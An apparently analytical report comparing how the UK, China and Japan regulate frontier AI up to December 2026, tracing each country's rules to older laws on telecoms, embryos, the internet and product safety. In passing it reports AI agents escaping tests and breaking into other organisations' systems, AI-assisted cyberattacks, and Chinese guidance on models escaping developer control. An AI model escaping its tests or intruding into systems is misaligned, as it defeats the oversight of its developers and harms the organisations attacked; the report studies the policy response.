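In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, supported it in a letter (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government opposes the bill, and Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but rarely leads to one.

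### The October 2026 measures

After AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems that summer, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The government's main answer came on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out four measures:

- using frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, after two pilots had found more than 1,000
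- considering stronger protection through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses
- planning for incidents that involve autonomous agents
- testing the latest models at the institute

The bill is the only one of these that would change the law. It would update 2018 regulations that implemented an EU directive on the security of essential services, such as hospitals and energy suppliers. It would place duties on those services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. A hospital would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but the bill as described that autumn would not require the developer of the AI used in the attack to do anything before releasing it. This is layering on an inherited EU law, and it treats AI as a new cause of an existing security problem.

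The AI Security Institute published its own priorities for developers on the same day, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", though best practice could later inform formal standards.

### Ten gaps in the law

Five weeks later, MPs called for legal powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, says the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and identifies ten gaps. Each gap resembles a problem that older British laws address.

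| Gap the committee found | How an older British law handles a similar problem |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Parliament set a 14-day limit for embryo research |
| No legal power to get access to models | Inspectors can enter embryo laboratories |
| No independent check of safety claims | Outside bodies assess risky products |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Laboratories must notify the safety regulator before work with modified organisms |
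| No proof of safety before release | Medicines need approval before sale |
| No duty to report incidents | Operators of essential services must report cyber incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Authorities can order product recalls |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Releasing a modified organism into the environment needs consent |
| Poor liability and compensation | Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective goods |
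| Weak protection for whistleblowers | A 1998 law protects employees who report wrongdoing |

The UK therefore did not lack templates, though with so many to choose from, almost any law that filled the gaps would look inherited.

The committee recommends combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. None of these is a new agency. The committee says in its summary that the institute "is not a regulator", and that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society accepts. This is closer to Warnock, who left the 14-day limit to Parliament, than to handing the whole question to an independent body. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had gone further in July and asked for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions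 for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Governments normally have two months to answer a committee, so a formal reply was not due until January 2027. Burnham came closest to giving one on 30 November, when he answered questions from the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. The institute had just warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One suspected case was an attack on the department that pays benefits.

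Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI away from bad actors. Byrne remarked that the principles echo the committee's report, according to a transcript of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The two overlap on incident reporting and independent verification, but Burnham did not promise to put his principles into British law. He "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and plans to seek agreement on the principles when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027.

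### Does the institute have an ancestor?

In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting child workers achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. The comparison supports his point that governments need expertise as well as laws. But the 1833 inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission and enforce the law there, and the institute has no such powers.

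The Voluntary Licensing Authority is a better match for the testing institute. It was also a group of experts working without legal power while politicians argued about a law. But the government created the institute, whereas the medical profession created the Authority, partly to prevent a ban.

The closest match to the testing institute's daily work is in telecoms security. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its network equipment and code for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by an official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, oversaw it. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. In July 2020, after American sanctions made Huawei's equipment harder to vet, ministers decided to ban purchases of its 5G equipment from the end of that year. In November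 2020 they introduced a bill giving themselves powers over such suppliers, which became law in 2021.

Huawei had a stronger reason to cooperate than AI developers do, because it wanted contracts with British networks and the government could influence those contracts. An AI company can sell its model in the UK without the institute's approval. The institute also works for the state and examines dangers to the public in general, such as AI models helping people develop biological weapons. The arrangement has precedents, but the technical work is largely new, and few forecasters in 2020 would have looked to Huawei's test centre to predict how the UK would govern AI.

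These precedents do help with timing. Statutory regulation replaced the voluntary embryo authority after six years, and legal powers over telecoms suppliers came 11 years after Huawei's centre opened. The same delays, counted from 2023, would put a British frontier AI law between 2029 and 2034. This suggests three years without a law is not unusual, though two cases chosen with hindsight can't support a forecast.

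### Why there is still no law

The UK's existing regulators and laws explain what the government relied on in place of a frontier AI law. Sunak's and Starmer's ministers both preferred to use existing regulators, and Parliament has acted faster where a regulator or an older law was already in place. Narayan's speech lists a ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent and a planned ban on social media for under-16s. American technology companies had reason to dislike both, so a general fear of offending them cannot explain why the UK has no frontier AI law.

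Political turnover only partly explains why the UK has no frontier AI law. The country had three prime ministers between the white paper and December 2026, and each change interrupted work on AI. But Starmer had two years and a majority of about 170 seats, so he could have passed a short bill, unlike the sponsors of privacy bills in a divided US Congress. Narayan, who had been an AI minister under Starmer, also gave Burnham's government some continuity.

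The timing of the delay suggests that foreign developers and their government influenced it. Labour shelved its bill soon after Donald Trump returned to office, with no change of government in Britain and no new objection from British regulators. Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, and the institute's main asset is early access to some of them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as carefully balancing those contacts against calls for regulation. Ministers were also worried about growth. In a Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer said that the UK "fears impeding growth and points to Europe" as a warning.

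This concern about cooperation has limits. The committee notes that most leading developers are based outside the UK's jurisdiction, but so are many carmakers that follow British safety rules to sell there. Several American developers signed the EU's code of practice rather than leave the European market. The UK does have less bargaining power than the EU because its market is much smaller, and a rule on sales would not easily cover models that a company uses only internally in California. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri say voluntary access has come under threat, and if it ended, the government would have less to lose from a law.

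On balance, the UK's wish to keep American cooperation and investment best explains why the promised bill disappeared. Without the bill, sector regulators remained the default, most likely because the UK had inherited that approach from earlier technology rules.

### Scoring the UK

| Feature | Position in December 2026 | EU-derived law | Telecoms | Embryo research | Finance and other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
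| Legal form | Soft law for models, existing statutes for uses | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Target | Binding rules on uses, voluntary tests of models | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Timing | Mostly after a breach, with voluntary tests before release | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Who decides | Existing regulators, within their sectors | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Power to stop | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1½ | 1 | 1 | 3½ |

Sector regulation scores 3½ out of 5. It loses half a point on legal form because the FCA's principles are binding and the white paper's are not. It loses another half point each on target and timing because none of the four regimes clearly predicted the institute's tests. EU-derived law gets half a point on who decides because the Information Commissioner is one of the regulators that already deal with AI.

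A forecaster who picked one of the four precedents at random would have averaged 1¾, no better than guessing. The sectoral score also depends on ministers having dropped a bill. If Starmer had made testing compulsory and put the institute in charge without giving it power to block a release, the score would have fallen to 2½.

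## China: approval before launch, from internet services to AI models

Chinese law at the end of 2020 supported the prediction that officials would regulate AI by quickly issuing administrative rules, each for a narrow type of service. Companies would have to file with the authorities or get their approval before opening a service to the public, and would be responsible for its content. A central internet regulator would enforce the rules and could order services offline.

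By December 2026, China governed chatbots largely by requiring approval before launch, but it addressed the most serious dangers of frontier AI mainly through guidance.

### The internet rules in force by 2020

In September 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on telecoms and on internet information services. Commercial websites needed a licence, and non-commercial ones had to file their details with the authorities. Sites in sensitive fields such as news and medicine also needed the consent of the ministry in charge. Every site had to display its licence or filing number and keep out nine kinds of banned content, including state secrets, rumours and pornography.

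The government set up a national internet office in 2011 and put it in charge of online content in 2014. The office, now called the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also belongs to the Communist Party, which gives it more influence than an ordinary agency. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires many online services to check users' real identities and stop banned content from spreading. For serious breaches, authorities can suspend a service, close a website or revoke a licence. Other agencies have similar powers. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator made ByteDance, now best known for TikTok, permanently close a popular joke-sharing app.

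Two later rules most closely resembled what China would do about AI. In November 2018 the CAC and the police ministry told companies to assess the security of any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" before launching it or adding important new technology. In January 2019 the CAC issued rules for services based on blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger. Providers had to file their details within ten working days of starting. The CAC had therefore already responded to one new technology with a narrow rule and a registry.

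China also required safety certificates for many electrical appliances and for genetically modified crops before they could be sold. Internet law was the better guide to future AI rules in 2020 because companies would offer most AI to the public as online services, which the CAC already regulated.

### Four AI rules in four years

| Rule | In force | Main duties | Closest older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
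| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File the algorithm, let users switch recommendations off | Blockchain services, 2019 |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label deepfakes, get consent from people whose faces or voices are edited | Online audio and video, 2019 |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Assess security, use lawful training data, keep out banned content | Security assessments, 2018 |
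| Labelling | September 2025 | Add visible and hidden labels to AI-generated content | Online audio and video, 2019 |

China issued its AI rules quickly. Officials finalised the rule on synthetic media five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published a draft rule on generative AI less than five months after the release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models started two years after China's final rule on generative AI.

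The rules were also narrow, with separate rules for separate applications, which O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) call a "vertical" approach in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*. The recommendation rule tells companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting content, and to avoid overworking delivery drivers, neither of which would make sense as a duty for a deepfake tool. The main element that applies across technologies is the algorithm registry, which the first rule created and the second reused.

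Some Chinese scholars describe this as deliberate reuse. Interviewed in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Dai Xin of Peking University's law school attributes China's AI governance to reusable tools that regulators developed for social media, online games and e-commerce.

Details in China's AI rules suggest that officials drew on earlier technology rules. The generative AI rule repeats the 2018 phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation, and the algorithm registry repeats the deadline of ten working days from the blockchain rules. The Communist Party wanted to control public information in 2000 and still wanted to in 2023, so officials might have written similar rules even if they had started from nothing, but that shared motive would not produce the same wording and deadline.

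### How a chatbot gets permission

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public goes through roughly these steps:

1. It assesses its own service against a technical document published in 2024 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values".
2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office. The application includes the assessment, a list of blocked keywords, the rules it gave to people labelling its training data, and its test questions.
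3. Provincial officials try out the chatbot and send the application to the CAC in Beijing, which can test it again.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the chatbot to a public list. The company can then launch it, displaying the filing number.
5. The company also files the algorithm in the separate registry, describing its type, its purpose and the results of a self-assessment. The rule sets a deadline of ten working days after the service starts.
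6. After launch, the company must deal with banned content, label what the chatbot generates and report changes to the registry. A major new function can require another assessment.

The TC260 document sets numerical standards for the first step. At least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 pieces of training data must be acceptable. When staff check the chatbot's answers to 1,000 test questions, at least 900 must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything political.

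Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies completed the approval process. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

Most of the procedure repeats older internet rules. The 2018 rule already required a security assessment before launch, and websites had displayed filing numbers since the early 2000s. The new steps are inspecting the training data and measuring how often a model refuses questions.

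China's generative AI rule requires only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and a 2003 law bars ministries from creating new licences through their own rules. In practice, however, officials treat the filing as permission. Website filing has long worked the same way, because Chinese hosting companies may not connect a site that has not filed. A forecaster who knew this would have expected approval before launch, even though the text of the generative AI rule might suggest paperwork afterwards.

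In the same interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences recommends moving algorithm filing and security assessments into higher-ranking law, which would give the requirements a firmer basis.

### Loss of control and weapons

The procedure mainly checks what a chatbot tells the public. None of the 31 risks in the 2024 document is specifically about a model helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escaping its developer's control. The generative AI rule also exempts research and internal use, so, much as in the EU, it leaves a gap for models that escape during testing.

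China covers these dangers mostly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first version warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that progress could exceed what people can predict and control. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents.

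The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it guidance in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but adds that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies. This makes it somewhat stronger than British guidance, because a company that ignores it may soon need the same officials to accept a filing.

| Subject | Binding rules | Guidance |
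|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Ethics review of some systems that make decisions autonomously | Framework 3.0, including its appendix on agents |
| Cyberattacks | A general ban on supplying programs made for hacking | Framework 3.0 |
| Biological weapons | The Biosecurity Law of 2020, which covers people and laboratories | The framework's warnings |
| Open-weight release | Filing for public services in China, technology-export rules | Framework 3.0's limits on downloading and using open models |

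China's ethics reviews are the closest it has to a binding rule on loss of control. According to the University of Turku, ten departments issued a trial guideline in April 2026 that requires organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees and links the reviews to algorithm filing. Systems that make autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas need a further expert review organised by the government. The guideline focuses more on who must examine a model than on what the model must be unable to do.

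Courts provide another check after harm occurs. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. In its official commentary, the court adds that developers and providers owe more care as a system's autonomy increases, and that the standard is stricter for robots.

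In July 2026, officials were also building a safety test for large models. It addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*), which are more ordinary failures than a model escaping.

Chinese developers have had less reason to be the first to worry about new dangers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* cites mid-2026 assessments that put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. China's leaders can therefore see some problems appear in America before Chinese companies face them. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has called for stronger AI security, and that officials are turning the framework's principles into rules for AI agents.

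### Open weights and exports

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of many of their models. Content rules work poorly for these models, because a user abroad can run a downloaded copy without using a Chinese service that the CAC could order offline.

In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the discussions partly to concern about Anthropic's Mythos. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted technology abroad but not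 access to a model through an API, which lets another company's software use the model over the internet.

Under the Chinese proposal, a customer in Paris could keep using a restricted model over the internet, but the developer might need permission to install it on a French server. The US Commerce Department had made a similar distinction for cloud software before its June order against Anthropic.

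In July, President Xi Jinping called both for open-source AI and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded in August that China had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. On 22 October, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Open release was therefore still possible, but under closer supervision.

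Export controls could be predicted from China's older export rules, but not from its internet law. In August 2020, while the US was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. A general Export Control Law followed in October. As in the American case, a forecaster needed to look at a body of law outside the four usual ancestors.

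### The general AI law

The State Council said in 2023 that it planned to submit a draft AI law to the legislature that year. Despite predictions that it would soon pass, China still had no general AI law by December 2026.

The legislature instead passed an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. The University of Turku describes it as the first mention of AI in national law. It provides for state support for AI research and calls for ethical rules and stronger risk assessment. It also raises the maximum fine for the most serious security breaches to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The amendment is a clear case of layering, because it adds a short passage on AI to an internet statute.

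The general law kept appearing on official agendas. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reported in March that the legislature planned only to step up research. In May the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, while the legislature listed AI among projects it would consider if they were ready. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) notes that the State Council also plans to revise its rules on internet information services, so officials are updating the old framework while preparing the new law.

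On 3 November an official at the state planning agency again promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no AI law among that session's results.

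The delay fits the history of internet law. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan suggested in 2023 that narrow AI rules might become building blocks for a broader law, as narrow internet rules had before the Cybersecurity Law. That took about 16 years, from the regulations of 2000 to the law's adoption in 2016. Zhi defends starting with narrow rules for AI too, arguing that a general law written too early would consist of empty principles. The internet case gave forecasters reason to expect several years of narrow AI rules first, though one case cannot establish how long the general law will take.

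The University of Turku warns that under the step-by-step approach, new applications can appear before anyone has written rules for them. General-purpose models make this problem worse, because one model can acquire abilities that narrow rules were never meant to cover.

### What happened after the gene-edited babies

Chinese rules on human gene editing show how quickly a permissive regime can change. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting such embryos but set no penalties. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, an offence that predated gene editing.

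The government approved a national ethics committee for science and technology in 2019. The Civil Code of May 2020 required research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and ethical standards. The legislature adopted the Biosecurity Law that October, partly because of the pandemic, and in December 2020 it made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The change from guidance to a criminal offence took 25 months.

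Someone who had studied only the gene-editing rules in October 2018 would have predicted more guidance without penalties. China's approach to loss of control was at a similar stage in 2026, so the framework could be a poor guide to what China would do after a serious accident at a Chinese AI company. The comparison is limited because few people in China had an interest in making gene-edited babies, so the country lost little by banning them, while the government wants companies to use AI throughout the economy.

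Biotechnology also influenced AI policy more directly. After the gene-editing scandal, China expanded ethics review across science and technology, and the April 2026 guideline applies that kind of review to AI. Forecasters could therefore have used the case as a precedent for AI review procedures as well as a warning about shocks.

### Campaigns and relaxation

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation swings between lax and strict. Leaders leave a growing industry largely alone until a problem alarms them. Agencies then compete to show that they are acting, often go too far and damage the economy, and leaders tell them to ease off. On her account, a forecaster should pay more attention to the current phase than to the existing rules.

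Developers have long needed approval before selling an online game in China. Regulators approved none from late March to December 2018, then resumed approvals. The requirement stayed the same throughout, so a developer could not have predicted from the rules whether a new game would reach the market that summer.

A broader campaign began in November 2020, when regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public. They fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 and acted against ride-hailing and tutoring companies that summer. By 2023 the economy was weak and officials were again promising to support technology companies.

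China relaxed its generative AI rule between the draft and the final version. The April 2023 draft would have required training data to be true and accurate, and would have given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version, in July, asked companies to take effective steps to improve the quality of their data, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted services not open to the public. Completed filings rose from 64 by the end of 2023 to 302 a year later.

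China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement had become stricter by 2026, largely because of labelling and new sector rules. The CAC's "clean cyberspace" campaigns had expanded to cover the misuse of AI, and local regulators had acted against services that had not filed. The export proposals also suggest a tighter phase. However, The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft plan calls for orderly development while making the spread of AI through the economy a top priority. Even someone who accepts the theory can therefore find it hard to tell which phase China is in.

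The theory also risks being unfalsifiable, since both a crackdown and a relaxation would fit it. Using it to make predictions requires specifying in advance what would cause the next policy shift. An accident at home or a politically embarrassing chatbot would make a crackdown more likely, while a weak economy or a widening gap with American developers would make a relaxation more likely.

Zhang's account is most useful for predicting how strictly officials will apply the rules, which has changed much more than the institutions have. The CAC kept its filing system through the relaxation of 2023, and stricter enforcement in 2026 relied on the same system. The current phase of enforcement matters more to a company deciding whether it can launch next month, but the rulebook is a better basis for forecasting which agency will decide and at what stage.

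### Scoring China

| Feature | Prediction from internet law | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Administrative rules | Administrative rules, with guidance on frontier dangers | 1 |
| Target | Types of online service | Public services and the models behind them | ½ |
| Timing | Before launch | Before public launch | 1 |
| Who decides | The central internet regulator | The CAC, often with other ministries | 1 |
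| Power to stop | Yes | Yes, for services in China | 1 |

Internet law scores 4½ out of 5, the same as product-safety law does for the EU's high-risk rules. It gets half a point for target because the process starts with a service but examines the model's training data. Under the 2024 technical document, a company that builds on someone else's model is also expected to choose one that has completed the filing, so the rules for services affect the underlying models too.

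The score is high because Chinese frontier models reach the public through chatbots and apps, which the CAC already knew how to regulate. If the test considered only loss of control and help with weapons, the score would fall to about 2, little better than guessing. It would lose the full point for legal form because guidance, not binding rules, covers these dangers. It would also fall because no body makes binding decisions about them in particular. Target and timing would each get half a point because the framework covers both models and their uses, and applies before and after launch without requiring approval. Only the power to stop a public service would still get a full point.

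## Japan: guidance first, then a law without penalties

Chinese officials decide whether a chatbot may launch, while Japanese ministries more often write guidance with the companies it covers and expect them to follow it. Someone who knew Japan's older technology rules at the end of 2020 would have predicted the same approach to AI, with voluntary compliance and light penalties. They would also have expected any statute to arrive late and mostly set goals.

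In early December 2026, Japan's AI law still had no penalties. But a government panel had just outlined a bill that would place binding duties on providers of the most capable AI and punish those that defied orders.

### The older rules

Japanese officials have long relied on "administrative guidance", meaning requests with no legal force. A 1993 law bars them from punishing a company for refusing. Companies usually comply anyway, because they expect to deal with the same ministry again over a licence or a subsidy.

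The trade ministry published guidelines on personal data in 1989, and Japan passed a data protection law in 2003. For more than a decade, each ministry supervised the companies in its own sector and issued its own guidelines. An independent commission took over in 2017. For most breaches, the commission must first recommend a change and then order it, and a company risks a fine only if it defies the order. The commission issued its first recommendation in August 2019, to a recruitment company that had sold employers predictions of which students would turn down job offers.

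A 2015 amendment requires the government to review the law every three years. As a result of the first review, the maximum fine for companies that defy an order rose from 300,000 yen to 100 million yen in 2020.

The telecoms ministry also tends to start with guidelines. In 2010 it asked mobile carriers to unlock customers' phones on request. Compliance was patchy, so in 2014 the ministry issued stricter guidelines and warned that it could order carriers to change their practices. In 2019 parliament restricted the handset discounts that carriers used to keep customers.

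Product-safety law is stricter. Manufacturers must test many electrical goods before sale, and ministers can order recalls. But manufacturers had no duty to report serious accidents until after a scandal in 2006, when the public learned that carbon monoxide from one company's gas water heaters had killed 21 people over two decades. Parliament then required them to report such accidents within ten days.

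Japan used both binding rules and voluntary requests for biotechnology. Genetically modified crops needed government approval, but in 2019 the health ministry only asked developers of some gene-edited foods to notify it before sale.

A forecaster had reason to expect Japan to govern AI through guidance, since the companies likely to build or use it already dealt with the telecoms ministry and the data commission. Product law suggested that a serious accident might change that approach.

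### Regenerative medicine

Japan's rules on regenerative medicine, which repairs the body with living cells, do not fit this forecast neatly. In 2012 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University shared a Nobel Prize for turning mature cells back into stem cells, and the government wanted Japanese companies to profit from the discovery. In 2013 parliament passed a law promoting the field and then two binding laws, which took effect in November 2014.

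One of them covers clinics, which must submit a treatment plan that a certified committee has reviewed, and the health ministry gets 90 days to examine plans for the riskiest treatments. Doctors who skip this step can go to prison, and the minister can halt treatment.

The other created conditional approval for products. A company that shows its product is safe and likely to work can sell it for up to seven years while it collects more evidence, and must then apply again. In 2015 Terumo won such an approval for HeartSheet after a trial with seven patients. HeartSheet is a patch of the patient's own muscle cells that treats heart failure. AnGes won conditional approval in 2019 for a gene therapy for blocked leg arteries. Both products left the market in 2024, after further data did not confirm that they worked.

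Japan will therefore pass binding law for a new technology quickly when it aims to promote that technology. Cell therapies seem to have needed a new law because companies could not easily sell them under the existing law on medicines. A software company, however, needs no permission to release a model. When copyright law threatened to obstruct AI, parliament amended it in 2018 to let developers copy works to train models. A careful forecaster in 2020 would have expected Japan to pass binding law where it removed an obstacle and to issue guidance elsewhere.

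### Guidelines, the Hiroshima process and a testing institute

In April 2024 the trade and telecoms ministries merged their earlier AI guidelines into one document for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Version 1.2, from March 2026, was the first to cover AI agents explicitly, according to TIMEWELL, a consultancy. The ministries are already revising the section on risks. The group advising them has nine members, six of them from companies such as SoftBank and Rakuten, according to the official list. The group met three times between August and October, and officials withheld their briefing papers each time, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

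The government has taken the same approach to copyright. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes non-binding draft rules that call for developers to disclose how they collect training data.

Japan also promoted voluntary rules abroad. It chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023 and started the Hiroshima process on advanced AI at that year's summit. By October the seven governments had agreed on 11 principles and a code of conduct. Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, protect them from theft, share information about incidents and label AI-generated content. Since 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published developers' own reports on how they apply the code. The code resembles Japan's domestic guidance, but it would probably have been voluntary under another chair too,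 because a G7 text needs the consent of all seven governments.

The government set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. It evaluates models and writes testing guides, but like its British counterpart it depends on developers' cooperation. In its first national AI strategy, the AI Basic Plan, the government promised to strengthen the institute's technical work, according to the law firm AMT (2026). TIMEWELL reports a plan to expand the institute to about 200 staff.

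### What the AI Promotion Act allows

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Cabinet Office's reasons for the Act were that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people worried about the risks. Of the Act's 28 articles, only Article 7 really addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Japanese Law Translation's English version, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), gives officials the following powers.

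| | What officials can do | What they cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask companies to cooperate, which Article 7 says they must | Cooperation, since refusal carries no penalty |
| Investigate | Collect information and analyse cases in which AI misuse harmed people's rights | Documents, access to a model or entry to premises |
| Advise | Give guidance and advice based on the findings | A change to the model or its release |
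| Publish | Release findings | Payment of a fine or withdrawal of a model |

Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says that officials may also publicly name a company that breaks its obligations. The Act does not mention this, so the power presumably comes from the phrase "other necessary measures" in Article 16.

If a chatbot leaked its users' medical records, for example, officials could use the AI Promotion Act to ask the developer what had happened, publish what they learned and recommend a fix. If the developer ignored them, they could do nothing more under the Act. The data commission could still order the company to protect the records, because the personal information law applies whether or not AI caused the leak. Most binding rules on AI in Japan likewise come from older laws on particular subjects.

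### An older promotion law

Japan has used this type of statute for decades. The IT Basic Act of 2000 is a close match. It was passed when the government feared that the country was falling behind on the internet.

| | IT Basic Act, 2000 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated problem | Adapting to a worldwide change in information technology | Slow development and use of AI, public anxiety |
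| Headquarters | Prime minister, all other ministers and outside experts | Prime minister and all other ministers |
| Main product | A priority programme for the government | A basic plan for the government |
| Role of companies | To lead, with government support | To use AI actively and cooperate with the government |
| Inquiries into harm | None | Article 16 |
| Penalties | None | None |

The AI Promotion Act's last ten articles cover the headquarters, from its establishment to the cabinet orders on details. They address the same subjects in the same order as ten consecutive articles of the IT law. Outside experts now sit on a panel below the headquarters, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*.

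A government drafting paper from December 2024 confirms that officials based the bill's principles on two older laws, one on science and innovation and a 2021 law on the digital society that replaced the IT Basic Act. But Japan's laws on space and cybersecurity also use much the same wording to set up headquarters, so the bill's resemblance to the older laws mainly reflects a standard form for promotion laws and does not explain why the government chose promotion.

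### The measures of 2026

The cabinet approved the first Basic Plan in December 2025 and a revised one on 14 July 2026. The draft revision highlighted AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that officials had allowed less than a week for comments. One Asia Lawyers notes that the final plan calls for constant review of the rules on AI, including the Act.

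Four days before the cabinet approved the plan, parliament changed the personal information law. The amendment makes it easier to use personal data for AI development and strengthens safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The data commission had proposed in January letting companies share some data without consent if they used it only for statistics or similar purposes, including AI training. The change fits the lesson of regenerative medicine, because an existing law stood in the way of a technology the government wanted to promote. It was also slow, as the commission had started this review in 2023.

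Cybersecurity rules became stricter on 1 October 2026, when operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids had to start reporting serious cyber incidents, which they had previously done voluntarily, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Parliament had passed the law in May 2025, so this was not a response to Mythos. An emergency package in November 2026 was more clearly about AI. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*, puts its cost at $63 million and says it includes a team that will use AI to look for weaknesses. The package gives the work to the government and network defenders, and requires nothing of AI developers.

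### A bill with penalties

The AI Promotion Act requires the government to review it in light of events, and a working group began the review in October 2026, less than 14 months after the Act took full effect. Some members doubted that Article 16 was working. They asked whether officials could use it when harm was only likely, since its text refers to cases where harm has already occurred (*日本時事新聞, AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案, 2026*).

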